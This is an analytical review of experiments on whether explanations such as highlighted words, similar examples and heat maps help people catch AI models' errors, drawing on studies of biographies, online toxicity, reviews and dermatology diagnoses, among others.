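Suppose a model sorts short biographies by profession, and one of them begins "She runs a busy surgery in Leeds". The model predicts "surgeon" and the interface highlights "surgery". An American reader may see nothing wrong. A British reader knows that a family doctor's practice is also called a "surgery", so they can use the same highlight to find the error and change the answer to "physician".

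Suppose a biography describes a woman who replaces knees at a hospital in Boston, and the model predicts "physician" with a highlight on "she". Most readers would think a pronoun is poor evidence of anyone's profession. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites earlier research in which women surgeons were significantly more likely than men to be misclassified, because men dominate the profession. A reader who knows about this bias can use the highlight as a clue that the prediction may be wrong. But if most surgeons are men, "she" does make "surgeon" a little less likely, and a prediction based on it can still be right. A reader who believes the model shouldn't use the word therefore still doesn't know whether the prediction is wrong.

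### The formal version

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned the argument into a theorem. They define three functions of a text x:

- the task decision boundary f(x), which gives the correct answer
- the model decision boundary g(x), which gives the model's prediction
- the model error z(x), which is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree

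A person has their own version of each function, in the form of beliefs about the correct answer, the model's prediction, and whether the model is wrong. These beliefs depend partly on H, the person's intuitions about the task. For the biography from Leeds, the beliefs are as follows:

| | Correct answer | Model's prediction | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | physician | surgeon | yes |
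| American reader | surgeon | surgeon | no |
| British reader | physician | surgeon | yes |

Chen, Feng and colleagues then draw causal diagrams, in which arrows show what determines what. Arrows run from the text and the model to the explanation E, because a program calculates the explanation from those two things. No arrow runs from f to E. A standard rule for reading such diagrams, called d-separation, then gives the key step: for a given text and a given model, the explanation carries no further information about the correct answer. In symbols,

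P(f(x) | x, g, E) = P(f(x) | x, g)

and the same holds for z(x).

The first theorem is that an explanation can improve people's idea of what the model predicts if they can't see the predicted label. The second is that once they can see the label, an explanation calculated from the model alone can't further improve their idea of the correct answer or of the model's error, unless one assumes something about their intuitions. Someone with no intuitions does best by following the model every time. A corollary is that complementary performance is impossible in discovering tasks without an assumption about people's intuitions.

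Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. From highlights on "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sports, but not whether the connection is correct.

People can use intuition to judge relevance, meaning whether the model should use a feature at all, or mechanism, meaning whether the feature counts towards the right answer. Either judgement helps only if it correlates with the model's errors.

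In a purely emulating task, people already know every answer, so they can spot errors from the predicted label and highlights can't help them find errors either. Highlights can therefore help with individual errors only for people who can recognise good evidence but don't always reach the right answer unaided.

One part of the result seems too strong. The proof holds the whole model fixed, but a person usually sees only its label, and signed highlights can also show how close the decision was. If five words count heavily towards "surgeon" and five count about as heavily towards "physician", the score is near zero. Such predictions are usually less reliable, and even the alien could see that the colours are evenly balanced. With two classes, it would still have no reason to override the model, since a narrow prediction from a reasonable model is more likely to be right than wrong. So the conclusion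 about decisions still holds for people with no intuitions, but even they can learn something from highlights about when the model is likely to fail.

### An experiment that removed people's intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies. Participants used two facts, education and age, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a prediction and which fact had mattered more to it. The researchers invented the predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted people's beliefs. For 106 participants, they replaced the names of the two facts with "feature A" and "feature B".

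People without the names agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, and people with the names agreed with 54.3%. This difference is expected if people without intuitions defer to a model, but its size depends on the experiment's design. Four of the eight predictions contradicted the belief that education matters more than age, so anyone who held that belief and ignored the model would have agreed with exactly 50%. The experiment measured only agreement, so it can't show whether people with intuitions were better at finding errors.

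The more informative results come from 70 people who said that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. In every profile, age and education suggested opposite predictions, as with a person in their mid-twenties who has a master's degree. The table shows how often these participants agreed with the prediction.

| | Explanation points to education | Explanation points to age |
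|---|---|---|
| Prediction fits the person's education | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Prediction contradicts it | 22.1% | 25.0% |

In the top row the predictions are the same, so the 7-point difference (p = 0.017) must come from the explanation. People trusted a prediction less if it seemed to rest on the wrong fact. But the prediction itself had a far larger effect, with agreement falling by 59 to 69 points when it contradicted the person's education and the explanation stayed the same. Participants seem mainly to have compared the prediction with their own answer, which they could have done without any explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues make the same point about the limits of comparing the two rows and don't claim that the experiment proves the theorems.

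### How people decide to override a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. Half judged people's incomes from a table of facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The models were 80.8% accurate on incomes and 75.4% accurate on biographies.

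Participants practised on five items with feedback, judged 16 items alone, and then judged the same 16 with the model's prediction. For eight of the items, they saw feature weights from LIME, as a bar chart for incomes and as coloured highlights for biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar items from the training data, with the true label and the model's prediction for each. The researchers deliberately included six items that the model got wrong, a large share of the 16.

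People drew on three kinds of intuition when they overrode the model:

- **The outcome.** One participant dismissed a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that some truck drivers earn a lot.
- **The features.** Another noticed that the model had picked up "university" but missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and concluded that the person was not a professor.
- **The model's limits.** Participants became suspicious when the model had been wrong about similar people, or when it gave a lot of weight to gender.

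Only reasoning about features follows the process described in the three premises. The participant who knew about truck drivers didn't need an explanation, and someone who sees the model fail on two similar people doesn't need to know what any word means.

Knowledge about features was not always enough either. In ten cases, people classified a biography correctly on their own, then changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction with highlights. In four of these cases, they accepted the model's prediction even though they had criticised the highlights, for example because the words were meaningless.

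The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| | Alone | With feature weights | With similar examples | Model on these items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Biographies | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 62.5 |

People did better than before on items where the model was right, whether the explanation showed feature weights or similar examples. On items where the model was wrong, their accuracy dropped with feature weights but not with similar examples. The drop was significant for biographies (p < 0.01) and marginal for incomes (p = 0.09).

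Chen, Liao and colleagues report counts that show where this advantage came from. The next table adds up the counts from both tasks, including only judgements on which the model was wrong.

| Explanation shown | Judgements | Right when alone | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Similar examples, model wrong on both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Similar examples, model right on at least one | 55 | 23 | 14 |

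Examples helped people keep their correct answers when the model had been wrong about both examples. Otherwise, people abandoned many of their correct answers, much as they did with feature weights. Seeing that the model had been wrong about both examples was also a very reliable warning that its current prediction was wrong, because such pairs never appeared next to a correct prediction.

This fits the theory well. The examples showed the true labels of similar people, which nobody can calculate from the model alone, so they gave participants new information about the task and about the model's errors. Feature weights gave them information only about the model. Chen, Liao and colleagues also suggest that the examples interfered less with people's own judgement, since participants could read the biography first, whereas the highlights were on the text itself. Some participants also found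 new evidence in the examples. One correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and so did the biographies of two similar people, both professors.

The study had only 26 participants, 13 per task, so it can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is or how much accuracy it adds. Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. No one saw a prediction without an explanation, so the predicted label, rather than the weights, may have caused the fall from 31 correct answers to 16.

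The complementary performance with examples also depends on the unusually high share of model errors. People who saw examples judged incomes correctly 90.8% of the time when the model was right and 38.5% when it was wrong. At the model's normal accuracy, these rates would give 0.808 × 90.8 + 0.192 × 38.5 = 80.8%, the same as the model alone. The same calculation for biographies gives 75.8%, against 75.4% for the model alone.

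### Other sources of the missing knowledge

The study by Chen, Liao and colleagues also gives a way to test whether people need to understand the words at all. The researchers marked the quarter of explanations in which the weights for and against the prediction came closest to cancelling out. These balanced explanations accompanied 53% of the judgements on wrong predictions and only 18% of those on correct ones. Balanced weights were therefore a warning sign that people could use without knowing anything about incomes or professions, but they hardly used it. When the prediction was wrong, they gave the right answer in 9 of the 41 cases with balanced weights and 7 of the 37 others. Judging a prediction from its highlights doesn't strictly require knowing whether each word is good evidence, but people seem to try to do it that way.

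Even people who know the words may reject a prediction because of a word that barely affected it if the highlights misrepresent the model, as LIME's can.

Feedback is a more serious challenge to the argument, because a person who finds out after each decision whether the model was right can learn which highlights to distrust. Even the alien could count how often the model was right when "basketball" was highlighted. Chen, Feng and colleagues allow for this, since their theorems concern a single judgement by someone whose intuitions stay fixed. They describe explanations that expand people's intuitions over time as a separate possibility.

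But learning this way is slow, and in many real decisions feedback comes late or never. If a model is wrong on one in ten of the texts in which a certain word matters, a person would need to see 22 such texts, with feedback, to have a 90% chance of seeing even one error (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90). They would need many more to estimate how often the word misleads the model, and the ten-review tutorials on fake hotel reviews were far too short for that.

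A designer could instead collect the feedback once and show everyone the result. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest telling people, for example, that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. Adding such a figure to a highlight would supply some of the missing knowledge. The argument is therefore sound for highlights calculated from the model alone, but it should conclude only that the knowledge must come from outside the model, either from the reader's memory or from another source.

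### Highlights as a guide to attention

Highlights might also improve decisions without helping anyone find an error. The theorems set an upper limit for a rational reader who takes in the whole text, but real readers skim. If "performs knee replacements" appears in the ninth line of a biography, a highlight may help someone notice it who would have missed it. That person then does better because they know more about the text, and may not think about the model.

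In the 2019 hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlights but no predicted label had no prediction to check, so their small gain may have come partly from the highlights directing their attention. People would still need task knowledge to benefit, because pointing the alien to "basketball" would achieve nothing. But directing attention is a way for highlights to raise accuracy without people finding errors or copying the model.

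Directing attention also has drawbacks. Participants in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues liked how highlights guided them or sped up their reading. But one complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the rest. Someone who reads this way may miss a decisive word that isn't highlighted and do worse than someone with plain text.

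### When intuitions about relevance mislead

According to this argument, people need task knowledge to find errors, but their beliefs about which words are relevant may not help them. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this with 600 people, who read 14 biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights from a model that used task-relevant words such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlights from a model that used gendered words, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Schoeffer and colleagues chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so all three groups saw the same predictions.

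Highlights did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with task-relevant ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these figures did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). People overrode the model significantly more often, by 4.5 percentage points, when they saw gendered highlights instead of task-relevant ones (Gallaga, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, University of Texas). The extra overrides affected correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

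Distrust alone could not help because of how the biographies were chosen. The model predicted that six women were teachers and six men were professors, and it was right about three in each group. It also correctly identified one woman as a professor and one man as a teacher. A participant who followed every prediction would get 8 of 14 right. A participant who rejected all 12 predictions that fitted the stereotype would correct six errors but introduce six new ones, and again get 8 of 14. To do better, people had to tell women who were professors from women who were teachers, and a highlight on "she" does not help them do that.

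Suspicion of gendered words could still improve accuracy in another set of biographies, if predictions based on "she" were wrong more often than others there. Whether it helps depends on how strongly implausible highlights correlate with errors, and readers usually have no way of knowing this.

The highlights changed how errors were split between women and men. People who saw no highlights mistook women professors for teachers in 41.3% of judgements and men professors in 21.9%, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights reduced the gap to 9.7 points because people made more such mistakes about men and fewer about women. Task-relevant highlights widened the gap, but they also made the model look fairer. People rated its fairness 3.5 out of 5 on average, against 2.5 with gendered highlights, even though its predictions were identical. A plausible highlight can thus lead people to accept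 a biased prediction.

Explanations that address fairness directly may do somewhat better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that they slightly improved people's performance in a parole task but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically.

### Matching highlights to human judgements of relevance

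If people have to sort relevant highlights from irrelevant ones, an interface could do some of the sorting. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking participants to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained BERT on only 200 reviews so that it would make a fair number of mistakes, and it reached 85.2% accuracy. They used LIME to generate ten signed highlights for each review.

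In this method, people first judge which words in ten sample reviews are relevant to whether a review is positive. A small logistic regression then learns from these judgements to predict whether people would consider any other word relevant. When a new review appears, the interface turns the highlights grey on words the regression predicts are irrelevant and leaves the others in colour.

In the first experiment, with 118 people, some participants named relevant words themselves, while others marked whether they agreed with the model's highlights. These judgements determined which words turned grey for each person. A control group saw the ordinary highlights. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06), though people who had named their own words tended to do worst. They had supplied only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, compared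 with 52 from people who reviewed the model's highlights. With so little to learn from, the method often greyed out useful words such as "best".

The second experiment, with 161 people, instead used the majority view of earlier participants. The results were much better on randomly chosen reviews, half of which the model had misclassified.

| | Ordinary highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
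| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement when the model is right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Agreement when the model is wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

(The middle row follows from the overall agreement rates that Lai, Zhang and colleagues report.) People rejected more wrong predictions and no fewer correct ones, so this gain, unlike those in the 2019 hotel-review experiment, can't have come from following the model more often.

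The benefit may not be robust. Two other groups in the same experiment judged the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment, and selective highlights again had no significant effect and tended to lower accuracy. Two of those reviews had accounted for an unusually large share of the mistakes in the first experiment, and Lai, Zhang and colleagues think that the fixed sample distorted the results. The gain on random reviews would also be smaller in ordinary use, where the model is 85.2% accurate. If people agreed with the model at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. No group worked without the model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people needed its help with film reviews.

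Selective highlights seem to work by removing misleading colours. The share of coloured words that pointed to the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% on reviews that the model got wrong, and barely changed on reviews it got right. Readers could have benefited just by paying attention to the balance of colours, because the display already reflected the panel's knowledge of English. Like the similar examples in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, selective highlights add information that does not come from the model.

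The method depends on a panel that can recognise good evidence. Almost any fluent speaker can tell that "masterpiece" matters in a film review and "this" does not. When the task is spotting fake hotel reviews, a panel would probably reject "Chicago", and the interface would play down one of the model's most useful cues. Lai, Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work if the panel knew little about the task, and they suggest asking experts. To discover new patterns, they propose the opposite approach of emphasising words that people find surprising.

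Selecting highlights can also hide the reason for an error. A panel would presumably call "she" irrelevant to whether someone is a surgeon. Turning the word grey in the biography of the woman who replaces knees would play down the best clue that the prediction is wrong. Lai, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting highlights can conflict with showing faithfully how the model works, which is partly why they kept the grey words visible. They suggest that where faithfulness is critical, an interface could keep all the original highlights and add a second mark to the words that people consider relevant.

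## Experiments on familiar tasks and on experts and novices

If the argument about task knowledge is right, highlights should be more useful for catching errors on tasks that people know well. Some experiments compare familiar tasks, which most people can do, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one, with less familiar tasks. Others compare people who know more about a task, as dermatologists do about moles, with people who know less.

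Familiar and unfamiliar tasks differ in many other ways, including how much more accurate the model is than unaided people. People do well without help on tasks they know, so the model's lead is smaller. In the 2019 hotel-review experiment, the model was almost 36 percentage points more accurate than unaided people, so people could gain a lot just by agreeing with it more often. On a familiar task, the lead might be two points or nothing. Familiarity could therefore make people better at catching the model's errors and still shrink the gain from assistance.

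Researchers can compare doctors and lay people on the same task, but they cannot randomly assign people to be doctors. The two groups also differ in education, confidence and their reasons for taking part. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving or withholding knowledge at random, either with a tutorial or by hiding the names of the facts, as Chen, Feng and colleagues did in their income task. But a short tutorial teaches far less than a medical degree, and hiding the names stops participants from using even the ordinary knowledge that a novice has.

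### Recidivism and forest cover

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared a task in which people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years with one in which they judged whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the reoffending task. Both tasks presented the evidence as a table of facts, not a text, so the explanations only loosely resemble word highlights.

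The recidivism experiment had 782 participants and the forest experiment had 561. Each person went through a tutorial and then 32 cases. For every case they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and gave a final answer. A control group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also saw one of four explanations:

- feature importance, or how much the model relies on each fact
- feature contribution, or how far each fact pushed the prediction towards one answer or the other
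- nearest neighbours, or similar cases from the data
- counterfactuals, or changes to the facts that would have changed the prediction

Feature contributions are the closest match to signed highlights, and feature importance to unsigned ones.

Wang and Yin used three criteria for a good explanation. It should help people understand the model, recognise when the model is uncertain, and calibrate their trust, which means following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these criteria. In the recidivism task, feature contributions met more of them than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people calibrate their trust even in that task, although they resemble how people explain decisions to each other.

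Wang and Yin conclude that explanations have very different effects on tasks where people have different levels of expertise. This describes the results fairly but doesn't establish that expertise caused the difference. With only one task at each level, the experiments can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of other differences between the tasks. The forest experiment was also smaller. If Wang and Yin divided each sample evenly among the five groups, they had about 156 people per group for recidivism and 112 for forest cover. Standard errors would then be roughly 18% larger in the forest experiment, so an effect of the same size could be significant for recidivism but not for forest cover.

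Researchers also disagree about whether predicting recidivism is a familiar task. Liu, Lai and Tan compared it with guessing people's professions from biographies and treated recidivism as the less familiar task. Both views are compatible with the pilot study, which only asked people to compare recidivism with forest cover. People are much more likely to have an opinion about whether a young man with four previous arrests will offend again than about what grows on a particular slope, but very few ever find out whether their opinions about defendants are right.

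Hotel reviews show the same gap. Most people have read many of them and would probably say so in a survey, yet unaided participants identified the fakes at chance level. Catching errors depends on whether people's beliefs about the evidence are accurate, which a question about prior knowledge doesn't measure. Accuracy without help is a better guide because it at least shows whether those beliefs lead to correct answers.

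The result therefore supports only the modest claim that explanations had more effect on a task about which people have opinions than on one about which they have almost none. It provides little evidence about tasks that people do well, and even the finding for recidivism may not generalize. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), which also used a recidivism task, people became more accurate when they saw a model's predictions, but adding explanations had no clear further benefit.

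### Familiar tasks on which highlights failed

Most people can recognise an offensive comment and can usually find the words that make it offensive easily. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) nevertheless found that highlights made no significant difference to accuracy.

They took comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had 54 people rate each one as toxic or not. Another 480 people, 80 per condition, each predicted for 48 comments what share of the raters had found the comment toxic. The participants chose from four answers: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more than three quarters. The interface highlighted passages in red if the model flagged them as toxic. Comments that the model classified as harmless had few or no highlights.

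Carton and colleagues deliberately picked comments that were difficult for the model. It normally chooses the right answer out of four for 86% of comments, but on this sample it was right only 37.5% of the time, while people working alone were right 54.4% of the time. Participants therefore couldn't improve just by agreeing with the model more often. The table gives the main results, in per cent except for the last column.

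| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Judged too mild | Judged too toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4 | 43.2 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5 | 53.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 37.5 | 100 | 39.6 | 22.9 | – |

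Accuracy did not differ significantly between any groups of participants. Highlighting only the most toxic passage did no better, nor did highlighting words that a simple word-count model associated with toxicity regardless of context.

Because there were four possible answers, these figures give only a range for overreliance. Agreement and accuracy can differ only on the 62.5% of comments that the model got wrong. On those comments, people who saw no prediction chose the right answer about 18 points more often than the model's wrong one ((54.4 − 43.2) / 0.625). People who saw the prediction chose the two about equally often, with a gap of 1.4 points with highlights and 1.6 without. They must have agreed with between about 25% and 51% of wrong predictions, with or without highlights. The predictions therefore led people towards the model's mistakes, and there is no sign that highlights reduced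 this effect.

Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Among people who saw no prediction, highlights raised by 7.7 percentage points the share of comments whose toxicity people underestimated and lowered by 4.6 points the share whose toxicity they overestimated. Both changes were significant. People seem to have examined the highlighted passages and paid less attention to the rest, so they missed toxic passages that the model had also missed. When people also saw the prediction, highlights tended to make them less willing to accept that a comment was toxic and more willing to accept that it was harmless. Knowing the task helps people question a highlight, but they can't do this when a comment has no highlights.

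Carton and colleagues suggest that people didn't need help finding the offensive words, and that the hard part was predicting how many other people would object to them, which highlighting doesn't make easier. Seeing a prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment. Adding highlights removed that delay, which was their only clear benefit.

Explanations with more content than highlights may help more on a similar task. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gave people short written statements of the prejudice that a post implied. On posts whose toxicity was hard to spot, machine-written statements improved performance by 2.4% and expert-written ones by 7.2%. Unlike highlights, which only point to words already on the screen, the statements could tell readers something they hadn't worked out.

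### Reviews that people and the AI judge equally well

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also wanted to prevent people from gaining by copying the AI, but did so by keeping it about as accurate as the participants. They selected 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews whose sentiment a neural network identified correctly 84% of the time. A third task used 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67% in a pilot. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every item whether they had been right. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they couldn't reach by following the AI every time.

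One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, such as 62.7%. Other groups also saw highlights, either for the predicted sentiment alone or for both sentiments in different colours. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also had highlights for the predicted sentiment. Both assisted groups achieved complementary performance, since they also beat the AI's 84%, but the highlights didn't raise scores further. Explanations also didn't significantly improve on showing confidence for the book reviews or for the LSAT questions, which used short written arguments instead of highlights.

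These averages could hide a large increase in overreliance. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the other eight. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The average scores also set an upper limit on overreliance for the beer reviews. To reach 89%, people must have overridden at least 31% of the wrong predictions ((89 − 84) / 16), so they followed at most about 69% of them. With highlights, the limit is about 75%. People almost certainly rejected some correct predictions too, which would make the true rates lower.

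The book reviews were an exception, as highlights for the predicted sentiment improved accuracy on the AI's errors by 5% compared with confidence alone. Unaided people judged most of those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. That explanation would fit the argument about task knowledge, but the learning also depended on feedback after every review. The gain was small overall, since 5 points on eight of the 50 reviews adds less than one point to total accuracy.

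Better highlights did not change the result. For both kinds of review, one of the researchers hand-picked a short, convincing phrase for each sentiment. For the beer reviews, 70% of people with these highlights found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But the people with hand-picked highlights were no more accurate than those with LIME's.

A likely reason is that few people used the highlights to check the AI. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described checking the AI's reasoning, and 9% used the explanations to read faster. In a task this familiar, it may be easier to read the review and decide than to work out whether the AI had good reasons.

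The benefit of showing the AI's prediction and confidence varied greatly across the study's three tasks. It improved accuracy over unaided people by 20.1% on the LSAT questions but by only 2.2% on the book reviews (relative gains, not percentage points). On the LSAT, the AI was often right where people were wrong, whereas on the book reviews, people and the AI mostly made errors on the same items. Adding explanations did not significantly increase the benefit in any of the three tasks.

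### Quiz players and birdwatchers

Comparing experts with novices on the same task removes some of these complications. In Quiz Bowl, an American trivia game, players hear a question clue by clue and can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. In *What Can AI Do for Me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) had experts and novices play it with a computer teammate. Players saw different combinations of the computer's guesses, the related text it had found as evidence, and highlights on the words linking this evidence to the question.

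This design lets researchers compare how much highlights help experts and novices. However, Bansal and colleagues list the experiment among those where explanations improved people's results but the AI alone would have done better. The computer was stronger than top trivia players, so even experts could improve by deferring to it. An improvement in either group therefore doesn't show that players used the highlights to tell good guesses from bad ones.

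In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied 136 people with different levels of expertise in identifying birds. The AI sometimes named the right species but gave an incorrect explanation. The researchers found that incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both influenced how much participants relied on the AI and how well they did with its help.

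Expertise could even be a disadvantage in such cases. If the AI correctly identifies a bird but its explanation describes the wrong beak, a birdwatcher may notice the mistake and reject the correct answer, while a novice may accept both and get the bird right. As with the highlighted pronouns in the biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, spotting a bad explanation helps only if bad explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions.

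### Lay people, medical students and physicians

The largest recent comparison is in dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone saw 12 photographs with an AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some people saw only these, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

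Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of each person's images and wrong on two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table shows the change in accuracy for each explanation, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
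| Heat map added | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heat map is the nearest equivalent to highlighted words, and it made very little difference. Compared with the bare diagnosis, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 0.7 points when the AI was wrong. The written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, and the extra harm from wrong advice was significant (p = 0.035). It still led to the highest average accuracy because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to a worse AI, the written explanation would lead to lower accuracy than the bare diagnosis if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.575).

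The physicians had a much harder task because they had to name the condition in each photograph themselves. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, its advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of that version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall.

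The physicians' low initial accuracy makes this conclusion doubtful. A physician who is already wrong can't lose accuracy by following wrong advice. The AI was wrong on two or three images per physician, which gives roughly 380 judgements. If the physicians were no better at these images than at the others, they had only about 44 correct answers to lose. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would appear just as resilient as one who ignored the AI. The lay participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy much more.

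Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks aren't directly comparable. To separate expertise from difficulty, they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also estimated the share of "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the AI got right. This share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). Greater expertise in skin conditions was also associated with less deference (p = 0.005).

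This is better evidence than the comparison with the public, but the definition does not separate deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. On two images that the AI gets wrong, this physician would miss both 78% of the time (0.885²), and could count as deferential without ever having followed the AI. People who are better at the task will look less deferential on this measure even if they treat advice the same way. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential members of the public were less accurate without help (65.8% against 72.5%).

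Explanations did not clearly improve the physicians' accuracy. Accuracy rose 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and 17.7 points with the written explanation, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.27). But the written explanations helped physicians judge how confident to be. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or refer the patient.

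In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the difference between the groups to clinicians checking the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people may use its explanation to form an opinion. In half the conditions, people saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. With written explanations, this order raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, which partly supports Xu's account. Some of the physicians' protection against deferring to the AI may therefore come from answering first, a step that designers could build into an interface for any user. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders in either group.

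Other research also casts doubt on whether medical training protects people from wrong advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, a review of practical issues, cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about dermatological questions, with and without a language model's answers. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians were more accurate overall with the model's answers, but they also relied on wrong ones.

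Explanations may suit specialists better if they use the specialists' own concepts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested an AI that marks a region of the image and describes the relevant feature in words. Dermatologists trusted this system more than an ordinary AI and were more confident in their diagnoses when using it. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports a benefit for accuracy as well. Both studies tested only specialists, so they can't show whether novices would benefit less. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a systematic review found 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer, but only three of them measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

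### Accuracy, overreliance and readiness to disagree

People who know a task could follow fewer of a model's wrong predictions for several reasons, only one of which involves using the explanation well. The figures below are invented and assume a task with two possible answers and a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Agreement when model right (A) | Agreement when model wrong (O) | Accuracy |
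|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Readier to disagree with everything | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Better at catching errors | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Knows the task and ignores the model | 85% | 15% | 85% |

The people in the last three rows all overrely less than the novice, but the one who is merely more willing to disagree performs worse than the novice. The person in the last row performs best and does not need the highlights. Lower overreliance among experts is therefore not evidence that explanations help them.

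The experiments show signs of both these alternatives. With highlights, readers of Wikipedia comments became more critical of predictions that a comment was toxic, but no more accurate. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 30% of people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions. The physicians' results could reflect any of the three patterns, because the published measures don't distinguish an error a physician caught from one they never considered.

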